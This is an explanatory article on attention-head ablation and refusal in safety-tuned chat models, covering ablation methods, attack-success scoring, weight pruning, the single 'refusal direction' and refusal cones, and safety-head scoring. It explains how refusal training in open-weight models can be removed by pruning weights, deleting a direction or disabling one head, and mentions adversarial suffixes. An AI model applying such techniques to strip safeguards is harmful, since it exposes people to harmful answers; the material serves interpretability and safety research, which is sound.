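# Attention-head ablation and refusal in safety-tuned chat models

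## Attention heads, refusal and what ablation does

Attention-head ablation is a way to study the function of parts of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chat models. An experimenter disables one or more attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that select which earlier words to read and copy information from them, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. Researchers first used the method on models for translation and text classification. More recently, they have used it to study refusal, in which a chat model turns down a request for help with something harmful because developers trained it to do so.

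Experiments conflict on whether disabling attention heads stops a model from refusing. In some, a model with a few heads disabled answers requests that it used to refuse. In others, disabling as many as twenty heads changes almost nothing, and sometimes the model refuses more than before. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter its parameters, so if refusal depends on a handful of heads, refusal training gives little protection once the weights are public. The results conflict partly because "disabling" a head can mean several operations and experimenters use different criteria for deciding whether a model has answered a harmful request.

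### From a request to a refusal

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

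Each layer has an attention part, made up of several heads, and a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for translation. Chat models use the half that generates text, in which each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

The vector for a token is a running sum. It starts as the token's own embedding, and every head and feed-forward network then adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, its final value is

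$$x^{\text{final}} = x^{\text{start}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} o + \sum_{\text{feed-forward}} m$$

where $o$ is the output of a head and $m$ that of a feed-forward network. What one component adds stays in the sum until another adds something that cancels it. As Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out, any component can therefore influence any later one, even many layers on. Removing a head takes its own term out of the sum, and it also changes what every later component reads.

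Pre-training leaves a model that continues text of all kinds. Safety fine-tuning comes afterwards and adjusts the parameters so that refusal phrases become likely after a harmful request. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, write the aim as making

$$-\log p(R \mid x_{\text{harmful}})$$

as small as possible, where $R$ is a refusal, typically one that opens with words like "I cannot". The expression is near zero when the refusal is almost certain and grows as it becomes less likely. It contains nothing about where in the network the refusal should come from. Training could spread the job over hundreds of heads and feed-forward networks or load it onto a few, and the objective would be equally satisfied.

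The opening tokens carry a good deal of the weight. Every later token depends on the ones already chosen, so a reply that begins with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, and one that begins with agreement tends to continue as an answer. A fairly small push on the probabilities at the first position can thus change the whole reply. "Towards refusal", in what follows, means a push of this kind: an addition to the residual stream that makes a refusal more likely. (Researchers estimate one such push, the refusal direction, by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones.)

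### Inside one attention head

Take the token at position $i$ and write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. The head's output at $i$ is

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

with weights

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The model learns the four matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ in training. $W_Q$ turns the current token into a query, and $W_K$ turns each token that the head can read into a key. The score $s_{ij}$ is high where query and key match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from growing simply because the vectors have many entries. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average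 the values $W_V x_j$, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream.

The formula has two parts. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head attends to, and the values and output matrix determine what it writes based on those tokens. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are separable, so a head could keep its attention pattern and write something else, or apply the same writing rule to different tokens.

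A head needs both its attention pattern and its output to contribute to refusal. At the end of a harmful request, it might attend mostly to the word that shows the request is harmful, and write a vector that raises the probability of an apology. An experimenter can disrupt either one, with quite different results.

### Ways of disabling a head

Zeroing is the oldest and plainest method. The experimenter replaces $o_i$ with zeros, so the head drops out of the sum. Zhou and colleagues get practically the same effect by multiplying $W_V$ by a very small number $\varepsilon$. The values sit outside the softmax, so the factor passes straight through:

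$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(\varepsilon W_V)\, x_j = \varepsilon\, o_i$$

The same operation with a factor such as one half is partial scaling, which reduces the head's output without removing it. A factor above one increases the output.

Replacing a head's output with a fixed vector, its mean output over a reference set of prompts, is usually called mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into that mean and the deviation from it on the current prompt. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zeroing removes both. Resample ablation, a related method, substitutes the head's output from another prompt.

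The reference set decides what survives. Mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the set and keep what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) puts it. Suppose a head writes about 0.8 towards refusal on every harmful request and −0.2 on every harmless one. Averaged over harmful requests alone, its replacement is 0.8, and the ablation leaves the refusal signal standing. Averaged over an even mixture it is 0.3. Two experimenters could both report "mean ablation" of this head and disagree about whether it matters. (Zhou and colleagues also tried a third kind of average, putting the mean of all the heads in place of the one under study.)

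Uniform-attention ablation works on the other half of the head. Here $\varepsilon$ multiplies $W_Q$ or $W_K$. It makes no difference which, because the score is a product of the two, and either way $s_{ij}$ becomes $\varepsilon s_{ij}$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero every exponential goes to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\varepsilon s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i}\exp(\varepsilon s_{il})} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{i}$$

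The token at position $i$ can attend to $i$ tokens, including itself, and each now gets the same weight. Zhou and colleagues, who brought the method to the study of refusal, call it "undifferentiated attention". Shrinking the scores doesn't shrink the total weight, because the softmax makes the weights add up to one. The head therefore still produces an output, which is now a plain average over the text so far.

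Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, reserve the term "total ablation" for methods whose replacement value carries no information about the prompt. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify. Uniform attention is only a partial ablation by their definition, because an average over the tokens of a prompt still depends on the prompt. It would therefore be wrong to describe the head as "removed".

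### A head with four tokens

A small example shows how far apart these operations can land. Let the prompt have four tokens, and reduce what the head writes to a single number, positive towards refusal and negative towards compliance. One token, the harmful word, has a value of +1. The other three have values of −1. The intact head gives the harmful word a weight of 0.9, and the rest share the remaining 0.1. It writes

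$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

Halving the head gives 0.4 and zeroing it gives 0. Under uniform attention each token has a weight of 0.25, and the head writes

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times (-1) = -0.5$$

Zeroing a head's output removes its contribution to later layers. Replacing its attention pattern with uniform attention makes the head push towards compliance on the sort of prompt where it used to push towards refusal, so the later layers receive a false signal.

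The intermediate steps show the same thing. For the weights to be 0.9 and 0.033, the harmful word's score must exceed the others by about 3.3 (the natural logarithm of 27). One can use this difference to calculate what happens as the factor shrinks.

| Factor | Output if it multiplies the values | Weight on the harmful word if it multiplies the queries | Output if it multiplies the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
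| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 1/3 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1/10 | 0.08 | 0.32 | −0.37 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

Shrinking an attention head's queries moves its output past zero, whereas shrinking the values only brings it closer to zero.

Suppose the model's other components contribute a total of +0.3, and the model refuses whenever the overall total is positive. With the head intact, the total is 1.1. Zeroing the head lowers it to 0.3 and the model still refuses, so an experimenter would conclude that the head hardly matters. With uniform attention the total is −0.2 and the model complies, so a different experimenter would conclude that refusal depends on this one head. Both measurements are correct, but zeroing only removes the head's contribution, while uniform attention replaces it with a contribution of −0.5, which pushes against refusal.

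The numbers in this example were chosen to produce its result. If the three other tokens had values of 0, uniform attention would leave the head writing 0.25, which is weaker than before but still favours refusal. If every sign in the example were reversed, the intact head would push towards compliance and uniform attention would make the model refuse more. The outcome depends on what the head would write about tokens it normally ignores, which can't be determined from its normal behaviour. A real head also writes a long vector rather than one number, and later layers respond to it nonlinearly.

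### What the replacement does in real models

Li and Janson call the two effects mixed in the example "deletion" and "spoofing". Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm the replacement value itself causes, either by making the model treat the prompt as a different one or by conflicting with the information in other components and producing activations that never occurred in training. To measure a head's importance, an experimenter needs the deletion effect alone.

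To separate them, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. No total ablation can do less, so any further damage from another such method is spoofing. They tested heads and feed-forward networks in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences in which the model has to supply the correct one of two names. For the median component, the minimum was 11.1% of the damage from zeroing, 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation and 17.7% of the damage from resampling. So zeroing is not neutral either. Zero means "no opinion" in the toy example, but it is an arbitrary value in a trained network, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it as typically outside the range of values that occurred in training. A silenced head and a misleading one therefore differ in degree, although only uniform attention still produces output computed from the prompt.

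The choice of ablation method matters more in some cases than in others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that disabled the five heads ranked highest for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open-weight model. Zeroing them cut performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 41%. Mean ablation cut it by about 36%, a difference within the spread between repetitions. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a test of uniform attention on heads that seemed to track grammatical structure in 59 models. The average effect on unfamiliar sentences was close to zero, and all 59 models kept perfect accuracy on familiar ones.

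A drop in score after ablation also needs a baseline, since disabling any part of a network may do some harm. Disabling five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by about 6%, with a large spread, so the 41% drop is clearly more than general damage. But when Li and Subramani zeroed the heads and feed-forward networks that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models, the damage was less specific. With one of their two scoring methods, disabling a task's own set hurt it by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling other tasks' sets; with the other, the gap was 5.4 points. Their sets consisted largely of feed-forward networks, so the result does not carry over directly to heads alone. It is still a reason to ask, whenever disabling some heads weakens refusal, whether disabling others would have done the same and whether the model can still do its ordinary work.

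Ablating an attention head usually changes little. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace head ablation by zeroing back to Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. Michel and colleagues took a translation model with 96 heads in its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, and zeroed those heads one at a time. Only eight of the ablations changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it. They then ranked the heads by how sensitive the model's error was to each, and removed them cumulatively, starting with the least important. They could remove 20% of the heads from the translation model, and 40% from BERT, a model for classifying text, with no noticeable harm. Performance fell sharply when they removed more.

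These models were small by present standards, and neither refused requests to begin with. But the pattern limits what a null result can prove. Kadem and Zheng note that if two heads do the same job, removing either has little effect, but removing both has a large one. Later components can also compensate for a removed one, which is called self-repair. So if a model still refuses after losing a head, it may never have used that head for refusal, or other components may be able to do the same job.

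### Counting answers to harmful requests

Experiments on refusal mostly report one number, the attack success rate. The experimenter puts a list $Q$ of harmful requests to the model, and a judge $D$ marks each response as a harmful answer (1) or not (0):

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q} D(\text{response to } x)$$

If the judge counts 30 answers to 200 requests, the attack success rate is 0.15. The term comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-tuned model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In an ablation experiment, the requests can be plain, and the "attack" is the change to the model.

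The measured rate of answers depends on the judge that classifies each response. A simple judge is a keyword list, which counts a response as a refusal if it contains any listed phrase and as an answer otherwise. Zhou and colleagues use one that includes apologies as well as "illegal", "responsible" and "However". A response that complied in full but called the requested act illegal would count as a refusal, making the rate too low. A refusal that contains none of the listed phrases counts as an answer, making the rate too high. Ablation makes this second error more likely because it can change a model's style. Zhou and colleagues noticed such changes when they read the outputs, and added phrases to their list to match.

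Keyword matching also misclassifies broken text. A damaged model may repeat one phrase or stop after a few words, and a keyword list alone counts both outputs as successful attacks because neither contains an apology. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat heavily repetitive responses as harmless, along with any shorter than 32 tokens where the limit was 128. This removes much of the nonsense but also discards brief harmful answers. With these filters, a low attack success rate is ambiguous, since the model may have refused or may have stopped making sense.

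The alternative is a classifier, usually another language model, which takes the request and the response and labels whether the response provides what was requested. It can detect a refusal in unfamiliar words, and it need not mislabel a response just because it contains "however". But a classifier may accept a confident answer that is wrong or too vague to be useful, because it checks whether the text looks like compliance and cannot test the content. It can also miss harm that takes specialist knowledge to recognise. The garbled output of an ablated model may be unlike anything in the classifier's training examples, which makes its label hard to trust. Two classifiers with different thresholds can give different rates for the same responses, so rates from two experiments are directly comparable only if both used the same classifier on the same requests.

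## Refusal removed by pruning weights or deleting one direction

Two papers from 2024 gave researchers a reason to look for small safety components, and the search for safety heads grew out of them. In one, a chat model mostly stopped refusing after losing less than 3% of its weights. In the other, thirteen models mostly stopped refusing after losing a single direction from the residual stream. Neither paper showed that refusal depends on a few heads. Developers have since replaced the models involved, and work from 2025 and 2026 has revised the idea of a single direction.

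### Weights that matter for refusal and little else

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Llama-2-chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, that contribute only to refusal. Such weights are hard to isolate because refusing also requires general abilities, such as understanding the request and writing a grammatical reply. Many weights that matter for refusal therefore matter for other tasks too.

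To separate the two, they scored every weight twice: once on harmful requests paired with the model's own refusals, and once on ordinary instructions paired with answers. The score of a weight $W_{ij}$ is the average over the examples of

$$\left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

where $L$ is the negative log-probability of the response. The derivative gives the rate at which $L$ changes with the weight, so the product estimates how much $L$ would change if the weight were zero. Wei and colleagues took the weights with the highest scores on the refusals and struck off those that also scored high on the ordinary instructions. (They call the remainder "neurons", though each is a single entry in a matrix.)

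The subtraction was essential. When Wei and colleagues removed the top weights for refusal without it, the 7-billion-parameter model lost all its safety, but its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Three of those tests offer two options and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. With the subtraction, removing 2.41% of the weights raised the attack success rate on 100 plain harmful requests from zero to 0.92 and left accuracy at 0.51. Wei and colleagues call this loss of general ability mild, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy above the guessing level. They also measured attack success with a keyword list, which can count nonsense as an answer.

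Their other method did less damage. A weight matrix is a sum of simpler matrices, which Wei and colleagues call "ranks", each of whose output lies along a single direction. They removed the part of the refusal-related ranks that was orthogonal (at right angles) to the ranks important for ordinary answers. The 2.5% in their abstract is an upper limit, equivalent to fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in a matrix. Removing at most six ranks per matrix produced an attack success rate of 0.71, with accuracy still at 0.58. The 13-billion-parameter version was more resistant. Its attack success rate stayed between 0.30 and 0.41 in the settings that kept accuracy between 0.60 and 0.62, and the setting that reached 0.91 lowered accuracy to 0.52.

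Smaller cuts also weakened refusal, but tests using only plain requests would have missed most of the damage. The intact 13-billion-parameter model resisted every adversarial suffix tested (a string optimised to prevent a refusal when appended to a request). After Wei and colleagues removed 0.93% of its weights, the suffixes succeeded 92% of the time and plain requests only 16%.

Wei and colleagues call the removed weights "sparse", but they are scattered through the weight matrices of every layer. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they make up 2.41% of the total, or more than 150 million weights. One attention head in that model has about 2 million weights, so the number removed is equivalent to about 75 heads, though the removed weights are not grouped into heads.

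Wei and colleagues also tried pruning whole heads. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 heads to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. About half of the classifiers were more than 95% accurate, and the least accurate reached 78%. They then pruned the heads with the most accurate classifiers, removing between 10 and 300. When the model kept the same level of ability, this weakened refusal less than removing scattered weights did. Information about harm is available almost everywhere in the model, so finding it in a head is poor evidence that refusal depends on that head.

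Wei and colleagues also tested whether freezing the safety-relevant weights preserves refusal during fine-tuning, which can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. They fine-tuned Llama-2-chat on 100 ordinary instructions with those weights frozen. The attack success rate was 0.94 with nothing frozen and still 0.89 with two thirds of all weights frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original mechanism. If so, removing the weights they found is enough to break refusal, but leaving them intact doesn't guarantee that refusal survives.

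### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, worked with activations instead of weights. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the positions after the user's text, where the chat template closes the user's turn and opens the reply. For layer $l$ and position $i$, the candidate direction is the difference between the two averages:

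$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $H$ is the harmful set, $B$ the harmless set, and $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ the residual stream for prompt $t$. Averaging cancels most of what varies within a set, such as topic and wording, and subtracting removes what the two sets share.

This gives one candidate direction for every layer and position. Arditi and colleagues tested each on held-out prompts and kept the one whose removal most reduced the probability of a refusal's opening word. Adding the chosen direction on harmless prompts also had to make refusal likely, and removing it had to leave predictions on those prompts nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector may just correspond to the word "I", which begins many refusals. Removing such a vector would suppress the word without changing the decision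 to refuse. The chosen directions came from layers between about a quarter and three quarters of the way through the models.

Two interventions test the direction. Write $\hat r$ for $r$ scaled to length one. Removal subtracts whatever the residual stream contains along it,

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x)$$

at every layer and every position. Addition is $x' = x + r$, at every position but only in the layer that $r$ came from. If removal stops refusals, the model needs the direction in order to refuse. If addition causes them, the direction is enough to produce one.

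Arditi and colleagues tested the effects of removing and adding one direction in 13 models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing the direction sharply reduced the refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

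They also measured attack success on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, using its classifier. The table gives the percentages for six of the models. A system prompt is standing instructions that the software places before the conversation.

| Model | Intact, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
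| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The Llama-2 results fit badly with the paper's title. With its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests even with the direction removed. Arditi and colleagues report that the prompt's content alone does not seem to explain the gap between model families. Something other than this direction still kept the Llama-2 models from answering.

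Deleting the direction harmed general ability less than Wei and colleagues' weight pruning did. Llama-3 70B scored 90.8% on the GSM8K mathematics problems without the direction and 91.2% with it. In all but two of the models, changes on GSM8K and two other tests of knowledge and reasoning were within the margin of error. Scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions on misinformation and stereotypes are close to what models refuse. They call the result an "existence proof" and concede that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the vector does, since it might equally represent harm or danger.

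### How a direction differs from a head

An attention head is a piece of machinery with its own weights, in one layer. A direction has no weights and no location. It is a way of reading the residual stream, and every component that writes to the stream can write along it. Taking the running sum of the previous section and measuring each term along $\hat r$ gives, again leaving aside the rescaling steps,

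$$\hat r \cdot x^{(l)} = \hat r \cdot x^{\text{start}} + \sum_{\text{heads before } l} \hat r \cdot o \;+ \sum_{\text{feed-forward before } l} \hat r \cdot m$$

The amount of refusal signal at layer $l$ is therefore a total, to which any number of heads may have contributed.

Suppose a model refuses when its heads' contributions along the refusal direction total more than 1. If 40 heads contribute 0.05 each, the total is 2. Zeroing one head leaves 1.95 and zeroing fifteen leaves 1.25, so the model still refuses. Now suppose one head contributes 1.5 and ten others contribute 0.05 each, which also totals 2. Zeroing the large head leaves 0.5, and the model complies. Removing the direction brings the total to 0 in both models. Arditi and colleagues' experiment would therefore give the same result for both, so it can't establish whether refusal depends on one head or many.

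Removing a direction also leaves less room for self-repair. Later heads can restore the signal of a zeroed head, but Arditi and colleagues removed the direction again after every layer's attention and feed-forward blocks, so nothing written along it could accumulate. A model can therefore stop refusing when the direction is removed, even if it still refuses after the loss of any single head.

The terms of the sum can be used to rank heads by how much each writes along $\hat r$. Arditi and colleagues used this ranking to pick out eight heads of a small Qwen model for their analysis of adversarial suffixes. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) traces the direction back through earlier layers to find the heads that contribute to it. Such a score measures what a head writes, but doesn't show whether the model still refuses without that head.

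### More than one direction

Averaging finds one vector per layer and position, so it could hardly have revealed several at the same place. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until adding it made the model refuse, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, the resulting vectors controlled refusal about as well as the difference in averages or better, with fewer side effects. For instance, the drop in TruthfulQA scores was 40% smaller on average.

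They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. A refusal cone is the set of all combinations

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

of $N$ mutually orthogonal vectors $b_k$, excluding the zero vector, in which every member controls refusal. The coefficients can't be negative, because a negative one would push towards compliance. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The quality fell as they added dimensions, since more of the vectors they sampled from a cone had little effect, and it fell faster in small models.

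A cone does not by itself show that there are several mechanisms. Deleting one of two orthogonal vectors from the residual stream leaves the amount of the other unchanged at that point, but the next layer takes the altered stream as input and may add less of the other vector as a result. Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting a vector orthogonal to the difference in averages weakened the difference in averages in later layers, and vice versa. They therefore set a stricter condition, that deleting either vector must leave the other's presence unchanged in every layer. Several vectors came close enough to meeting this condition to be treated as independent and still controlled refusal, though each new one did so less well than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together weakened refusal further than removing the difference in averages. Removing several differences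 in averages from different layers brought no such gain.

This is good evidence against a single mechanism, with some reservations. The search optimised every vector towards the same target replies, which Wollschläger and colleagues had produced with the original direction, and they acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the vectors could be. An optimiser can also find vectors that would block refusal but normally play no part in it. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that optimised prompts alone can suppress one of the independent vectors.

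In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue against a single refusal direction by considering more kinds of refusal. Models also decline requests that are incomplete, beyond their abilities, or based on the assumption that they have a body. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are orthogonal. Yet adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details.

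The differences between the directions were clearer when they were removed. Deleting the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 remained for the categories unrelated to safety. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusals in every category. A single vector can thus disable several kinds of refusal because it blends their directions, so one successful deletion is weak evidence that refusal has only one direction.

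### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents refusal or harm, and their data could not have settled the question because the harmful prompts were also the ones the models refused. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also uses a difference in averages, on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but sorts the prompts by whether the model refused them instead of by whether they were harmful. The two methods sort a prompt differently when a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

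*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmfulness from refusal in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B by studying harmful prompts that the models answered and harmless prompts that they refused. It compares the residual stream at the last token of the user's request with that at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. At the end of the request, the harmful prompts that the models answered resembled other harmful prompts, but at the end of the template they resembled prompts that the models accept. The harmless prompts that the models refused showed the opposite pattern. Removing the template tokens reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama-3 refused from 96% to 58.9%.

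Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the template. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions had different effects. The researchers therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, so that a model that classified it as harmful had to answer "Certainly" instead of "No". Adding the harmfulness direction on harmless requests moved the answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The refusal direction apparently produces a negative reply without changing how the model classifies the request.

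The two also come apart under fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their internal measure of harmfulness hardly moved. (They report a similar result for the refusal representation, so fine-tuning may not work by erasing either.)

This distinction may explain why pruning heads whose outputs separated harmful from harmless requests had so little effect in Wei and colleagues' experiments, because their classifiers could detect recognition of harm in heads that had no part in the refusal. When ablating a head does stop refusals, the head may have helped the model either to recognise the request as harmful or to turn that recognition into a refusal, and the attack success rate would rise in both cases. Asking the ablated model whether the request could cause harm would help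 distinguish the two.

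## One head in Llama-2-7b-chat

Wei and colleagues chose which heads to prune by how well their outputs separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues instead chose heads by how much removing them changed the model. In Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 1,024 heads, disrupting a single head raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 4% to 64%. The machine-learning conference ICLR selected Zhou and colleagues' paper for an oral presentation in 2025.

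The effect is large but depends heavily on the set-up. About half of it remains when requests are in the model's own chat template, and it is weaker in a closely related model. Refusal hardly changed when Zhou and colleagues zeroed heads chosen for a whole dataset instead of making the heads' attention uniform.

### Scoring a head on one request

The direct way to find such a head is to disable each one in turn, generate full replies to a set of harmful requests and count how many the model answers. Zhou and colleagues estimated that this would take about 850 hours on one A100 GPU. Their method took six hours because it doesn't need full replies. It relies on a model's refusals of different requests starting in much the same way, so disabling a head that matters for refusal should immediately change the next-token probabilities.

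They call the measure the Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships. For a request $q$ and a head $h$ it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$\text{Ships}(q,h) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid q)\,\ln\frac{p(v \mid q)}{p_{-h}(v \mid q)}$$

Here $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, $p$ is the intact model's distribution, and $p_{-h}$ is the distribution with the head ablated. The score is zero if the ablation does not change the distribution and positive otherwise.

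The score measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose the intact model gives a probability of 0.90 to an apology, 0.05 to a word of agreement and 0.05 to some third opening. Ablating one head moves 0.40 from the apology to the agreement, which gives a score of 0.42. Ablating another head moves the same 0.40 to the third opening, which might begin a differently worded refusal or nonsense, and the score is again 0.42. Ablating a third head raises the apology to 0.99 and splits the rest evenly between the other two openings. This makes the model more likely to refuse, yet it also gives a positive score, 0.14.

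Zhou and colleagues argue that any departure from the refusal distribution suggests a shift towards answering. That is a reasonable assumption for a model that refuses nearly everything, since it has little room to become stricter. But a high score only makes a head a candidate, and the evidence that it matters for refusal has to come from the model's replies.

They therefore computed the score of every head for each request, ablated the highest-scoring one and let the model write up to 128 tokens. The requests came from three public collections, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. With uniform-attention ablation, the average attack success rate rose from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7b-chat, and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna-7b-v1.5, a chat model fine-tuned from the same Llama-2 base. The abstract's claim of 16 times more harmful answers is the ratio of 0.64 to 0.04, which is large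 largely because the starting rate was low; the ratio for Vicuna is about two.

The paper and a talk describe the main chart differently. In the paper, the bars compare two ways of choosing tokens (always the most probable, or a random draw from the top five) and two prompt formats. In slides from March 2025, Zhou and colleagues describe the bars as comparing two ways of choosing a head (the top one, or a random one of the top five), with stripes marking a safety system prompt. The paper is the better guide because its appendix details the token sampling and prompt formats and rules out system prompts in the main experiments.

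Zhou and colleagues put the change at 0.006% of the model's parameters. One head's query matrix in this model has 4,096 × 128 entries, or 524,288, which is about 0.008% of 6.7 billion. They compare this with three earlier methods that, by their estimate, altered between 3% and 5% of the parameters and had attack success rates between 0.58 and 0.73. However, the share of parameters changed is a poor measure of how much a change disturbs a model. Shrinking one query matrix alters the head's output at almost every position, and that output affects every later layer.

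### Scoring a head on a whole dataset

A head chosen separately for each request might reflect that request's topic or wording. To find heads that matter for harmful requests in general, Zhou and colleagues extended the score to a whole dataset. This version compares internal activations instead of output probabilities.

They take the residual stream at the last layer for each request in a harmful set $Q$ and stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix $M$, with one row per request. (Takeshi Kojima, in slides for a Japanese reading group on the paper by Zhou and colleagues, explains that each vector belongs to the last token of the prompt.) Singular value decomposition then factors the matrix:

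$$M = U \Sigma V^{T}$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ ranks them by how much of $M$ they account for. Zhou and colleagues keep the first $r$ columns of $U$, which span an $r$-dimensional subspace. They repeat the procedure with a head ablated, and measure how far the new subspace has turned from the old one. The principal angles between the two are

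$$\phi_k = \arccos \sigma_k\!\left(U_{\text{intact}}^{T}\,U_{\text{ablated}}\right), \qquad k = 1,\dots,r$$

where $\sigma_k$ denotes the $k$-th singular value of the product and both matrices contain only their first $r$ columns. The head's score is the sum of the angles.

With $r = 1$, this is the angle between two vectors. For example, the intact model might represent three requests in nearly the same way, so that the leading column of $U$ is (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). If ablating a head changes the column to (0.80, 0.60, 0.00), the third request no longer shares the pattern common to the other two, and the angle is about 36 degrees. If ablation leaves the column unchanged, the angle is zero.

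The vectors in this example have one entry per request, because the requests are the rows of $M$. The score therefore measures changes in how the requests relate to one another. An ablation that rotated all the activations in the same way would leave $U$ unchanged and score zero, even if it turned every refusal into an answer. Kojima had a doubt about this step too. He remarked that Wei and colleagues' pruning paper, which is cited in support of it, seems to be about something slightly different. The paper's "ranks" are directions in a layer's output, whereas the columns of $U$ are patterns across requests.

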